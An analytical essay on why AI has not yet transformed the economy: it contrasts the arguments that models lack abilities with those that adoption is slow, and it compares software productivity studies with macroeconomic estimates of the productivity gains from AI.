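An accounting firm might have 20 employees who each ask Claude a few short questions a day, save twenty minutes and go home earlier. The Census Bureau would count the firm as using AI, but the hours measure and a count of reasoning tokens would both show almost no use. Anthropic's researchers would give half weight to the tasks involved, and a McKinsey survey would record no effect on profit. Every figure in the table would be the same whether the accountants were ignoring a tool that could prepare most of their clients' tax returns or had tried it on the returns and found too many mistakes.

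## Slow adoption or missing abilities

People who argue about unused AI mostly disagree about whether the typical accounting firm ignores a capable tool or has tried the tool and given up. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) blames the tools. He calls the diffusion lag explanation "cope", slang for a comforting excuse, and thinks people use it to gloss over what the models can't do.

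### A worker on a server

Firms hire people all the time, even though they can't be sure how good a new employee is, a bad choice is expensive, and anyone they hire needs months to learn how the firm works. Patel argues that an AI system that worked like a person on a server would be much easier to take on, because it could read all the firm's messages and documents in minutes, and the firm could start another copy of one it already trusted. Such workers would therefore spread faster than human ones, in his view, and the companies that sold them would earn trillions of dollars a year. AI companies earn far less, so he concludes that the models lack something people have.

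Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. At a dinner he attended, a biologist described looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that every laboratory prepares slides in its own way and nobody would pay for a separate training programme for every small task, whereas a person can learn such a task from a few corrections.

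In February 2026 he gave an example of his own while interviewing Anthropic's chief executive, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said language models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing the best clips from a transcript, but he can't coach them as he would an employee. A video editor who has worked for him for six months knows his taste and his audience, so he still hires people.

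Patel credits Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, with the comparison behind his argument. Byrnes asks how skilled, enterprising immigrants manage to join an economy immediately, and says that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do the same. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (Byrnes, 2025), he defines AGI as a system that can do by itself what ambitious adults do, such as running companies and learning new skills, and says that it does not exist yet.

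Byrnes forecast that a future AGI would spread quickly, and Patel infers that today's models are not AGI because they have not. The inference is sound, but few people in this dispute would deny the conclusion. Amodei told Patel that he doesn't think we are basically at AGI either. A model can fall far short of a person and still be able to do a lot of work that nobody has given it. Office computers couldn't learn on the job, and large firms still took five to seven years to get the full gain from them.

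The comparison with immigrants is also imperfect because existing institutions were built to help human workers. Firms have contracts, insurance and references designed for them, and people know roughly who is responsible when a doctor makes a mistake. Even so, skilled immigrants often have to wait. A radiologist who trained abroad usually has to pass American exams and complete several more years of supervised training before she can practise in the United States. Similar rules could delay an equally capable AI system.

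### The gap between revenue and pay

Patel wrote that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that the AI laboratories' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude" (about 10,000 times) lower. If knowledge workers earn $20 trillion to $50 trillion, the laboratories' revenue would be $2 billion to $5 billion. The upper estimate of earnings is generous, since Patel later told Amodei that all the world's workers earn upwards of $50 trillion.

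Anthropic alone was earning more than that. Amodei said its annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $9–10 billion during 2025. OpenAI was larger, and the table assumes the rest of the industry earned twice as much as Anthropic. For late 2026, the table assumes $100 billion for the whole industry. Another year of tenfold growth would have brought Anthropic to that figure by itself, although Amodei guessed that growth would slow.

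| Laboratories' yearly revenue | Gap if pay is $20 trillion | Gap if pay is $50 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, Anthropic alone: $10 billion | 2,000 times (3.3 orders of magnitude) | 5,000 times (3.7) |
| End of 2025, all laboratories: $30 billion (assumed) | 670 times (2.8) | 1,700 times (3.2) |
| Late 2026, all laboratories: $100 billion (assumed) | 200 times (2.3) | 500 times (2.7) |

The gap was therefore closer to three orders of magnitude than four when Patel wrote, and is probably between two and three now. A gap of several hundred times is still very large, so correcting the figure doesn't refute him.

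A bigger problem is that revenue measures what customers pay, which may be much less than the work is worth. Suppose the models did a tenth of all knowledge work, which people would have been paid $2 trillion to do. If competition pushed the price down to 5 per cent of that, the laboratories would earn $100 billion. They would also earn $100 billion by doing half a per cent of all knowledge work and charging as much as people do. We can't tell from revenue alone which case is closer to the truth.

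### Institutions that take their time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold nearly the opposite view. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that even a system that met some agreed definition of AGI would take decades to change the economy. Companies would first have to build useful products for each field, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments and courts would have to settle the law, all of which happens at the speed of people and institutions. They are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers, because a firm would still have to test them carefully and fit them into its work.

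They accept that today's models lack the ability Patel cares about. They imagine a much more competent version of o3, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and say it still couldn't acquire skills from experience without further training and would probably fail badly at many real tasks. They disagree with Patel about what would happen if somebody fixed this. He thinks such a system would spread faster than human workers do, while they think its spread would still take decades.

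Their main evidence is the history of electricity, computers and the internet. But some of the delay in those cases came from waiting for a better or cheaper technology. Once manufacturers could buy cheap power, they seem to have reorganised within ten or twenty years, perhaps faster. The history is stronger evidence for a delay of years after a technology is ready than for a delay of several decades.

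Ethan Mollick has replied to Patel that much of what makes firms work is unwritten. An AI system that reads every message in a firm won't learn that one customer always gets an extra week to pay if nobody wrote it down. A new employee doesn't know this at first either, but can learn it by watching and asking questions. Unwritten knowledge is a much bigger obstacle to a worker who can't learn that way, so Mollick's reply partly supports Patel. The firm could still remove the obstacle without a better model by writing down what its staff know.

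Slow adoption may also be one reason AI lacks some abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's longer paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that each round of AI progress has to wait until the last one is widely deployed, according to *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on it by Second Thoughts. Developers can't easily find out in a laboratory how a model fails in an insurance office. The commentary notes that programming may be an exception, because developers can more easily improve a model's programming ability in the laboratory.

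### Fast, but not infinitely fast

Amodei takes a position between these two. He told Patel there was about an even chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, or five at most. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

His best example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A developer can set it up very easily, and one at a large company has no obvious reason to start later than one at a start-up. Yet large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups do. Their lawyers have to approve it, it has to pass security checks, and senior managers have to justify the cost and explain the plan to the people below them.

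Start-ups and large companies can buy the same model, so a difference in the model's abilities can't explain the delay. The tool may be less useful in a large company's older code, though. Amodei sells Claude Code, so he has a commercial reason to blame missing sales on slow procurement. But he also plans Anthropic's spending around slow adoption. He said that buying enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue in 2027 would bankrupt the company if demand came a year late.

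The two men disagreed most clearly about learning on the job. Patel thinks the laboratories' spending on practice environments, where models learn to use a web browser or Excel, shows that they don't expect models to pick up such skills by themselves. Amodei answered that the aim is to teach general skills through many examples, as earlier training on a wide range of internet text did. He added that a model can read about a million words at once, which would take a person days or weeks. By reading a company's code, he said, it learns what a new engineer might need six months to learn. Patel replied that coding is unusual because few other jobs keep such a complete written record.

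### Software as a test case

Programming is the best field for testing these views because it is the most likely to have already got past the usual obstacles to adoption. The models are strong at it, the tools are cheap, programmers need no licence, and most of the work leaves a digital record.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and measured productivity by counting merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check and add to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 2.09 times as many,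 44.3, in April 2026, ten months after the request.

Because other things changed at the company too, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 46 per cent. About 12 per cent came as soon as a developer started, and the rest built up with use. Two alternative methods gave gains of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

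The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. None of these figures measures how useful the extra code was.

The data can't show whether the gain that built up with use came from developers getting better with practice, which would be evidence of slow adoption, or from better models. Anthropic released three new models during those ten months. The researchers tried to separate the effect of the releases from the effect of experience, and tested their method on an invented release in August 2025, when no new model appeared. The method found as large an effect for the invented release as for the real ones.

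The age of the code made a clearer difference. AI raised output by 44 per cent in code collections created since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, a gain not statistically distinguishable from zero. If a model could learn from reading the code everything that an engineer learns in six months, we would expect a large gain in old code too. The reasons for an old program's oddities are often known only to the people who wrote it, which fits the views of both Patel and Mollick. However, the newer code also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the cause.

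### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Checking all this code became the main difficulty. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, while AI reviewed about 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many current developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. The table shows how much developers' output rose once they had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

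| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human work. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which means that more code is a very poor substitute for human checking. For a single stage, with equal weights that I have chosen for illustration, the formula would be:

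output = (0.5 × code^−3 + 0.5 × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

If human work stays the same, 2.8 times as much code raises output by 24 per cent, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26 per cent. Past a certain point, a firm gains almost nothing from writing code faster and has to speed up the checking instead.

Demirer and colleagues also studied four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has grown on three of them and hardly changed on the fourth. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them. The data leave out software that companies build for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

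Patel also asked Amodei about METR's trial, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 tools. METR (2026) has since said that AI probably speeds developers up more now, but that its newer data are unreliable. More and more developers refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI, and METR can't accurately time people who run several agents at once.

### Results that fit both views

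If missing abilities were the main cause of the gap, gains should arrive with new models, and similar firms using the same model should get similar results. If slow adoption were the main cause, gains should keep growing while the model stays the same, and similar firms should get very different results. Most of the evidence from software fits either account:

| Result | If the models fall short | If adoption is slow |
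|---|---|---|
| One company took ten months to double its pull requests | Better models arrived during that time | Developers needed practice |
| AI helped little with old code | Models can't work out what the code leaves unsaid | Nobody has documented or modernised the code |
| Releases grew far less than code | AI's code still needs people to check it | Firms have not reorganised the checking |
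| New apps did not increase total use | The extra apps are poor | Customers take time to find good ones |

Some evidence favours slow adoption. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of the Python functions, or small units of code, that American developers produced. At the company with the target, AI contributed to about 90 per cent of pull requests by April 2026. The two figures measure different things at different times, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many programmers used AI much less than they could have.

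The company's experience with code review suggests the same thing. People checked a smaller share of the code, yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so some of the old checking may have been unnecessary. But reversals are a crude measure because they reflect only the faults that somebody notices. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers still disagree about whether human review is now the bottleneck or an essential safeguard. One company, StrongDM, instructs its AI agents that people must not review code.

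A company could test the two views by keeping a randomly chosen half of its developers on one model for a year and giving the other half each new model as it came out. Both groups would gain experience, so the difference in their output would show the effect of better models. The growth in the first group's output would show how much could come from practice and reorganisation.

### Why AI could spread faster than electricity

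Patel's argument gives good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electric motors did, even if today's models fall short of human workers. Most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs, and a firm that can drop a model at little cost has less reason to wait for a better one than a factory owner had to wait for a better motor.

Improvements are also easier to copy with AI. Manufacturers had to rebuild factories one at a time, but a bank that finds a good way to check loan applications with AI can use it in every branch the same week. If developers train a model to avoid a common mistake, everyone who uses the next version benefits.

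Unlike motors, AI can also do some of the work needed to adopt it. Amodei gave the example of an old program that checks code before release and has to be rewritten before a company can use Claude Code fully. Claude can rewrite it, but somebody has to notice the problem and ask. If models became good at finding such problems themselves, this part of the delay would be much shorter.

Other delays would hardly change. A model can draft a contract in a minute, but the other side still has to agree to it. Amodei pointed out that Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, although people badly wanted them. We should therefore expect AI to spread fastest where one person can try it, check the result and undo a mistake, and much more slowly where a mistake could injure a patient or many people have to change their work together.

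Ten months is much shorter than the decades factories took to reorganise around electricity. But the company that doubled its pull requests was unusually keen on AI, so others will probably take longer.

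## How much output today's AI could add

How much more would firms produce if they eventually solved their problems with checking, contracts and unwritten knowledge? Most estimates start from Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under this theorem, when people find a cheaper way to do something, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the percentage saved multiplied by that activity's share of the economy. If bookkeeping makes up 10 per cent of all costs and becomes 20 per cent cheaper, the economy frees 2 per cent of its resources for other uses, so TFP rises by 2 per cent. Crafts's estimate of the saving from cheaper steam power uses the same reasoning.

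For AI the rule becomes:

TFP gain ≈ share of all costs in tasks that AI can help with × fraction of those tasks where people use it × average cost saving

Suppose AI can help with tasks that make up 30 per cent of costs, people use it in 40 per cent of them, and it cuts the cost of those tasks by 25 per cent. The gain is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 3 per cent. In the table, only the breadth and speed of AI adoption vary.

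| Share of suitable tasks where people use AI | Total TFP gain | Gain per year if this takes 10 years | Gain per year if this takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5% | 0.15 points | 0.05 points |
| 40% | 3.0% | 0.30 points | 0.10 points |
| 60% | 4.5% | 0.45 points | 0.15 points |
| 80% | 6.0% | 0.60 points | 0.20 points |

The same AI adds twelve times as much to yearly growth in the bottom row of the third column as in the top row of the fourth. As with computers, the gain is a one-time rise in output.

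The table probably overstates the effect of wider adoption, because the people who gain most from a technology tend to adopt it first, as Iowa farmers did with hybrid corn. If the average saving were 40 per cent when people used AI in a fifth of suitable tasks, but 25 per cent when they used it in four-fifths, the gain would increase two and a half times, from 2.4 to 6 per cent, instead of fourfold.

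### Acemoglu's low estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated as a draft in 2024. He gets it by multiplying four numbers.

He takes the share of the economy in tasks that AI could speed up, 19.9 per cent, from the task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues that Anthropic's researchers also used. To estimate how many of those tasks would be worth handing to AI, he uses a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. Maja Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated that at current costs it would pay American firms to use it in only 23 per cent of the tasks where it could work. The saving in labour costs, 27 per cent, is the average of the gains in two trials, 40 per cent in professional writing and 14 per cent in customer service. He then multiplies by 0.57, labour's share of the cost of these tasks, because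 saving workers' time doesn't reduce other costs such as rent.

The result is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or about 0.7 per cent over ten years. That is 0.07 percentage points a year, too little to notice in the official figures.

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high. The trials covered tasks with a clear measure of success, which AI can learn easily. Finding the cause of a persistent cough depends much more on the patient, and nobody may ever learn whether the diagnosis was right. When he allows for harder tasks like this, his estimate falls to a little over half a per cent.

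The 23 per cent figure is the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs. A manufacturer may have to develop a separate camera system for each inspection job, but an office worker can use one chatbot subscription for dozens of tasks. Acemoglu also leaves the figure unchanged for ten years, in effect assuming that AI doesn't become cheaper to use in that time.

### The same formula with higher inputs

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses Acemoglu's formula and gets almost ten times his estimate. The table shows where the difference comes from.

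| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy in tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Fraction of those tasks where AI would pay | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

The three ratios multiply, so moderate optimism about each one produces a very different estimate, even though no single input is ten times higher. If Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's 19.9 per cent and kept their other inputs, their estimate would fall from 0.68 to 0.23 points a year.

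Their case is strongest on the share of tasks where AI would be cost-effective. Svanberg and colleagues also calculated how this share would grow as AI became cheaper. If computing costs kept falling by about 22 per cent a year, the share would reach about 50 per cent within ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80 per cent.

The 60 per cent figure is much more doubtful. It comes from a study by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023) that compared what AI can do with the abilities each job requires, which is a looser test than whether AI could halve the time a task takes. The 40 per cent saving comes from trials of tasks chosen because AI seemed likely to help with them, so applying it to half of such a broad group of tasks probably overstates the total.

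Aghion and Bunel also include a trial in which programmers gained 56 per cent, which Acemoglu left out because its programming task was so narrowly defined. Given the uncertainty, they report a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year around their central figure.

In a separate calculation, they assume that AI will raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. Labour productivity in Europe grew by 1.8 per cent a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1 per cent a year from 1921 to 1932, so a repeat of electrification would add 1.3 percentage points a year. A repeat of the American computer boom would add 0.8. The calculation can't show whether AI is as important as electricity, because it assumes that it is. It also attributes the whole speed-up to electricity, while Bakker and colleagues attributed only about a seventh of American TFP growth in the 1920s to it.

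### Adoption paths from older technologies

In *Miracle or Myth?*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) assumed that either 23 or 40 per cent of firms would adopt AI within ten years. They based the lower figure on the spread of electricity and the higher one on that of computers and the internet. They estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. The gain in labour productivity is larger because firms invest in more equipment when it becomes more productive.

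They also modelled how industries affect one another, which the simple formula leaves out. Cheaper software reduces costs for the insurers that buy it, which raises the total gain. But people want only so much more software or legal advice. If they spend the money they save on nursing and building work, where AI helps less, those slow-improving industries become a larger part of the economy and hold back its growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

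A follow-up paper, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), uses an average gain of 30 per cent from the three most precise trials. Unlike Acemoglu, the OECD economists don't multiply this by labour's share of costs. They reason that a worker who finishes sooner also uses the office and computer for less time. Multiplying by labour's share reduces Acemoglu's gain from 27 per cent to 15 per cent.

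The adoption estimates include only firms that use AI regularly in their core business, not those where staff occasionally use it to draft an email. The projections assume that adoption will grow as it did for electricity (slow), computers and the internet (medium) or mobile phones (fast). In the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany, between 30 and about 60 per cent of firms would use AI this way by 2034.

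Filippucci and colleagues expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Japan and Italy. Most of the difference comes from what these economies produce and how many of their firms already use AI. AI could speed up 50 to 80 per cent of tasks in finance, software and professional services. Together with telecoms and media, these sectors make up about a quarter of the American economy, compared with about 15 per cent in Japan and Italy. For comparison, the OECD economists cite estimates that computers and communications equipment added 1 to 1.5 points a year in the United States during the 1990s boom.

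Diffusion explains only part of the gap between 0.4 and 1.3 points. The slow scenario assumes the abilities of 2023 language models on their own, while the medium and fast ones assume that programmers also build extra software around them. The fast path is also optimistic about how quickly firms will adopt AI. Mobile phones spread quickly because people could use one the day they bought it, without reorganising anything.

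Estimates have risen a little since then. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) estimates from data on 65 American industries that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

### Time savings in Claude conversations

All these estimates rely on a handful of trials to measure how much time AI saves. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) instead used 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai. For each one, Claude estimated how long a skilled professional would have needed without AI and how long the user took with it. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and Claude saved about 80 per cent of that time.

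The researchers matched the conversations to the government's list of occupational tasks. They weighted each task by the share of working time it takes up, which Claude also estimated, and by its occupation's share of all American wages. They counted no gain for tasks that did not appear in the sample. If everyone adopted the models of late 2025 for the tasks that did appear over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year and TFP by an extra 1.1.

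This figure is much higher than Acemoglu's mainly because Anthropic assumes that AI saves more time on the tasks it affects. Anthropic's method measures a speed-up by its logarithm, so an 80 per cent time saving, which makes a worker five times as fast, counts as ln 5, or 1.61. A total gain of about 18 per cent over ten years therefore implies that these tasks take up about 11 per cent of the wage bill (0.18 / 1.61). In Acemoglu's calculation, AI affects 4.6 per cent of the economy. So Anthropic assumes that AI affects about two and a half times as much work, but saves about six times as much on it.

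### Why the savings may be too high

Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks whose actual times developers had recorded. Claude ranked the tasks almost as well as the developers' own forecasts did (a correlation of 0.44 against 0.50), even though it saw only a title and a short description. But on average it tended to overestimate how long tasks take, which would exaggerate the time saved. It also tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

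A bigger problem is that the transcript leaves out any work done after the chat ends. A lawyer may spend an hour checking a contract that Claude drafted in five minutes, and that hour doesn't appear in the data. The randomised trials that Anthropic lists found savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 per cent, and one found a loss. Some tested older models, but the trials also counted more of the work around the task.

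People also choose what to bring to Claude. If a financial analyst uses it only for the one report in five that suits it best, the calculation applies the saving on that report to all five. Some of the work might also never have been done by hand. For example, teachers finished curriculum tasks in 11 minutes that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours. Without Claude, a teacher might have reused last year's plan, in which case the new plan may be better but hasn't saved her four hours.

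Another problem is that AI doesn't always succeed. In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million conversations and multiplied each task's time saving by the share of attempts that Claude rated successful. The estimate fell from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year. For business customers who connect Claude to their own software, it fell to 1.0.

### Tasks that AI doesn't speed up

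The January revision also dealt with a hidden assumption in the simple formula. In an invented example, a teacher splits a 40-hour week evenly between planning lessons and teaching them. AI makes planning five times as fast, so the same lessons now take 4 + 20 = 24 hours. If she used the spare time to plan and teach more lessons, she could teach 40 / 24, or 1.67 times as many.

But Anthropic's original method gives a logarithmic gain of 0.5 × ln 5 = 0.80, which means that her output rises to 2.24 times its earlier level. This would be true only if she could make up for a shortage of classroom time with much more elaborate planning. The original method sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another, at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, Anthropic's formula gives 1.67, the same as adding up the hours.

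With that lower elasticity, the estimate for the whole economy falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 percentage points a year. Allowing for failed tasks as well gives 0.8 for Claude.ai and 0.6 for business customers. If the elasticity were 1.5, meaning workers could easily shift towards whatever AI does best, the estimate before allowing for failures would be 2.2 to 2.6 points. The lower figures are more believable for most jobs, since a nurse can't replace a visit to a patient with better notes. Evidence from programmers also supports them, as far more code led to only slightly more finished software.

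These results also suggest that a more reliable model would add little if the elasticity is 0.5, since counting every attempt as a success raises the estimate by only about 0.1 points a year. Once the teacher's planning takes only four hours, her time in class limits how much more she can teach, however good the plans are. Extending AI to tasks it barely affects today would add more.

Nobody can be sure how many such tasks there are. When Anthropic's researchers moved to a sample of a million conversations, they saw many rare tasks for the first time. They counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations, a threshold they chose because it reproduced their earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. Counting every task with at least 15 would have given about 5 points. Fifteen conversations in a million show that a few people have tried using AI for a task, but that is almost no evidence about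 whether everyone else could. Still, some uses that are rare today will become common, so 1.8 points isn't a firm upper limit.

Anthropic also sells Claude, which produced most of the numbers. But the company published the corrections that cut its own headline figure by more than half.

It assumes that everyone adopts AI within ten years, which is more adoption than in any of the OECD scenarios. If people used AI for only half of this work by then, the estimate that accounts for failures and bottlenecks would fall to between 0.3 and 0.4 points a year, roughly the bottom of the OECD's range for the United States.

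### The estimates side by side

The table gives yearly gains in percentage points. The labour productivity figures for Acemoglu and for Aghion and Bunel's task-based estimate are conversions by the OECD economists.

| Estimate | AI models it describes | Adoption assumed | Horizon | TFP | Labour productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2023 or earlier | 23% of suitable tasks | 10 years | 0.07 | 0.1 |
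| Aghion and Bunel, tasks | 2023 or earlier | 50% of suitable tasks | 10 years | 0.68 | About 1 |
| Aghion and Bunel, history | None in particular | Same as electricity or computers | 10 years | | 0.8–1.3 |
| Filippucci and colleagues (2024), United States | 2023, with extra software in some cases | 23% or 40% of firms | 10 years | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Filippucci and colleagues (2025), United States | 2023, with extra software in some cases | 30% to about 60% of firms | 10 years | | 0.4–1.3 |
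| Anthropic, November 2025 | Late 2025 | Everyone, for tasks in the sample | 10 years | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, January 2026, with failures | Late 2025 | Everyone, for tasks in the sample | 10 years | | 1.0–1.2 |
| Anthropic, January 2026, with failures and bottlenecks | Late 2025 | Everyone, for tasks in the sample | 10 years | | 0.6–0.8 |

Several of these estimates use the same ratings and the same few trials, so they are less independent than eight rows suggest.

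All the task-based estimates also describe outdated models. The task ratings date from 2023, and the customer-service trial began in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Only Anthropic's estimates use models from 2025, and those predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Newer models can do more kinds of work and longer tasks, so an estimate for the models of late 2026 should assume that AI can help with a larger share of tasks.

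It is less clear that the estimate should use a larger saving on each task. In the trial that Acemoglu left out, programmers with an early AI assistant finished a small exercise in 56 per cent less time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers using AI agents from 2025 and 2026 submitted about 46 per cent more work over whole months. The second result is more impressive because it covers far more of the job, but it doesn't suggest that savings have multiplied.

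To raise TFP by 10 per cent, AI would have to help with, for example, tasks that make up half of all costs, people would have to use it in 80 per cent of those tasks, and it would have to save a quarter of the cost. The savings in the trials already reach that level. But half of all costs is a lot for software that can't do physical work, and 80 per cent adoption within ten years would be much faster than firms adopted electric motors.

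### What the arithmetic leaves out

Hulten's theorem measures the savings from doing the same work more cheaply, so it can miss larger gains from reorganising the work. When factories adopted electric group drive, the fuel they saved was worth less than 1 per cent of their costs, so the theorem would have predicted a tiny gain. The large gains came when manufacturers rearranged their factories around the motor.

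An insurer might do something similar if AI let it settle most claims during the customer's first call and do without the departments that pass files to one another. Of the estimates in the table, only Aghion and Bunel's historical one allows for gains like this, because it assumes AI will do as much as electricity or computers did. Anthropic acknowledges that the largest benefits of earlier technologies came from such changes and that its method can't predict them.

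Some of the gain may also come from people getting better at using the models they already have. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that people who had used Claude for longer attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to succeed. Practice may explain this, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude, which would leave the more successful ones among the long-time users.

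These estimates also leave out new products. An economist in 1890 could have estimated the saving from cheaper electric light, but not the value of the refrigerator. AI may lead to products that nobody has thought of yet. Some of the benefits to consumers will never appear in output figures, because most ChatGPT users pay nothing.

Critics of Acemoglu object most strongly to his omission of research. Faster research could raise growth permanently, rather than raising output only once as cheaper office work does. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that he leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy, and that AI could double the rate of productivity growth if it made research even moderately more productive. Aghion and Bunel also leave out research, and say their figures could be too low as a result.

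But research has slow steps too. Aghion and Bunel mention GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposed a very large number of new materials. People still have to make and test each promising material, just as they have to review the code that AI writes. Research is a small part of the economy, and most discoveries take years to become products, so little of this gain would arrive within the ten years the table covers.

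Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's effect on innovation is already visible. They attribute half of the growth in American labour productivity from 2017 to 2024, or about 1 percentage point a year, to software products and software research. But that figure covers all software, and most of the period came before ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how much language models contributed.

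Other economists have built models that include more of these effects. In *GATE* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, higher output pays for more computing power and better algorithms, which let AI take over more tasks and raise output again. The model also includes bottlenecks and the cost of investing quickly. But the rapid growth it predicts depends on AI continuing to improve, so it is a poor guide to how much the AI of 2026 could add to output without further improvement.

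## What would follow if AI progress stopped

People who ask what today's AI could do without further improvement often have different kinds of stop in mind. Three cases cover most of them:

- In a freeze, nobody trains a new model or retrains an old one. People can still write better instructions for the models of late 2026, connect them to other software and reorganise work around them.
- Under a cap, nobody builds a general model more capable than today's best. Developers can still train existing models for particular tasks, such as processing insurance claims, and can make cheaper models that do what the best ones do now.
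- In a pause, general models stop improving for a year or two, and everybody expects the improvement to start again.

The slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September 2026 is milder than a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that slowing down might give researchers "an extra year or two" to make models safer before they reach critical levels of capability. He said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

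Dario Amodei has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a real pause, modelled the effect and found that the wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic has promised a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would cause a delay of about four weeks if the company kept it up throughout the coming acceleration. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks this is hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

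The estimated delays come from the group's own model and are very uncertain. But large companies are many months behind start-ups in adopting Claude Code, and even the longest estimated delay is shorter than that, so firms would gain little time to catch up.

### Forecasts since 2025

In May 2025 Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that we should expect AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if AI progress totally stalled. He argued that the work is so valuable, and data on it so easy to collect, that automating it would be economically worthwhile "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model".

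That forecast needs to be scaled back, because feeding tasks to a model means training it further, which a freeze rules out. Bricken's colleague Sholto Douglas, who agreed with him, said that current algorithms were sufficient if developers had enough of the right data. He imagined training a model on recordings of "every screen in America" and then letting it practise on jobs with a clear result, such as building a website that people like. Such a model would almost certainly be more generally capable than anything on sale in 2025. In Douglas's version, the invention of new training methods stalls, but the models keep getting better.

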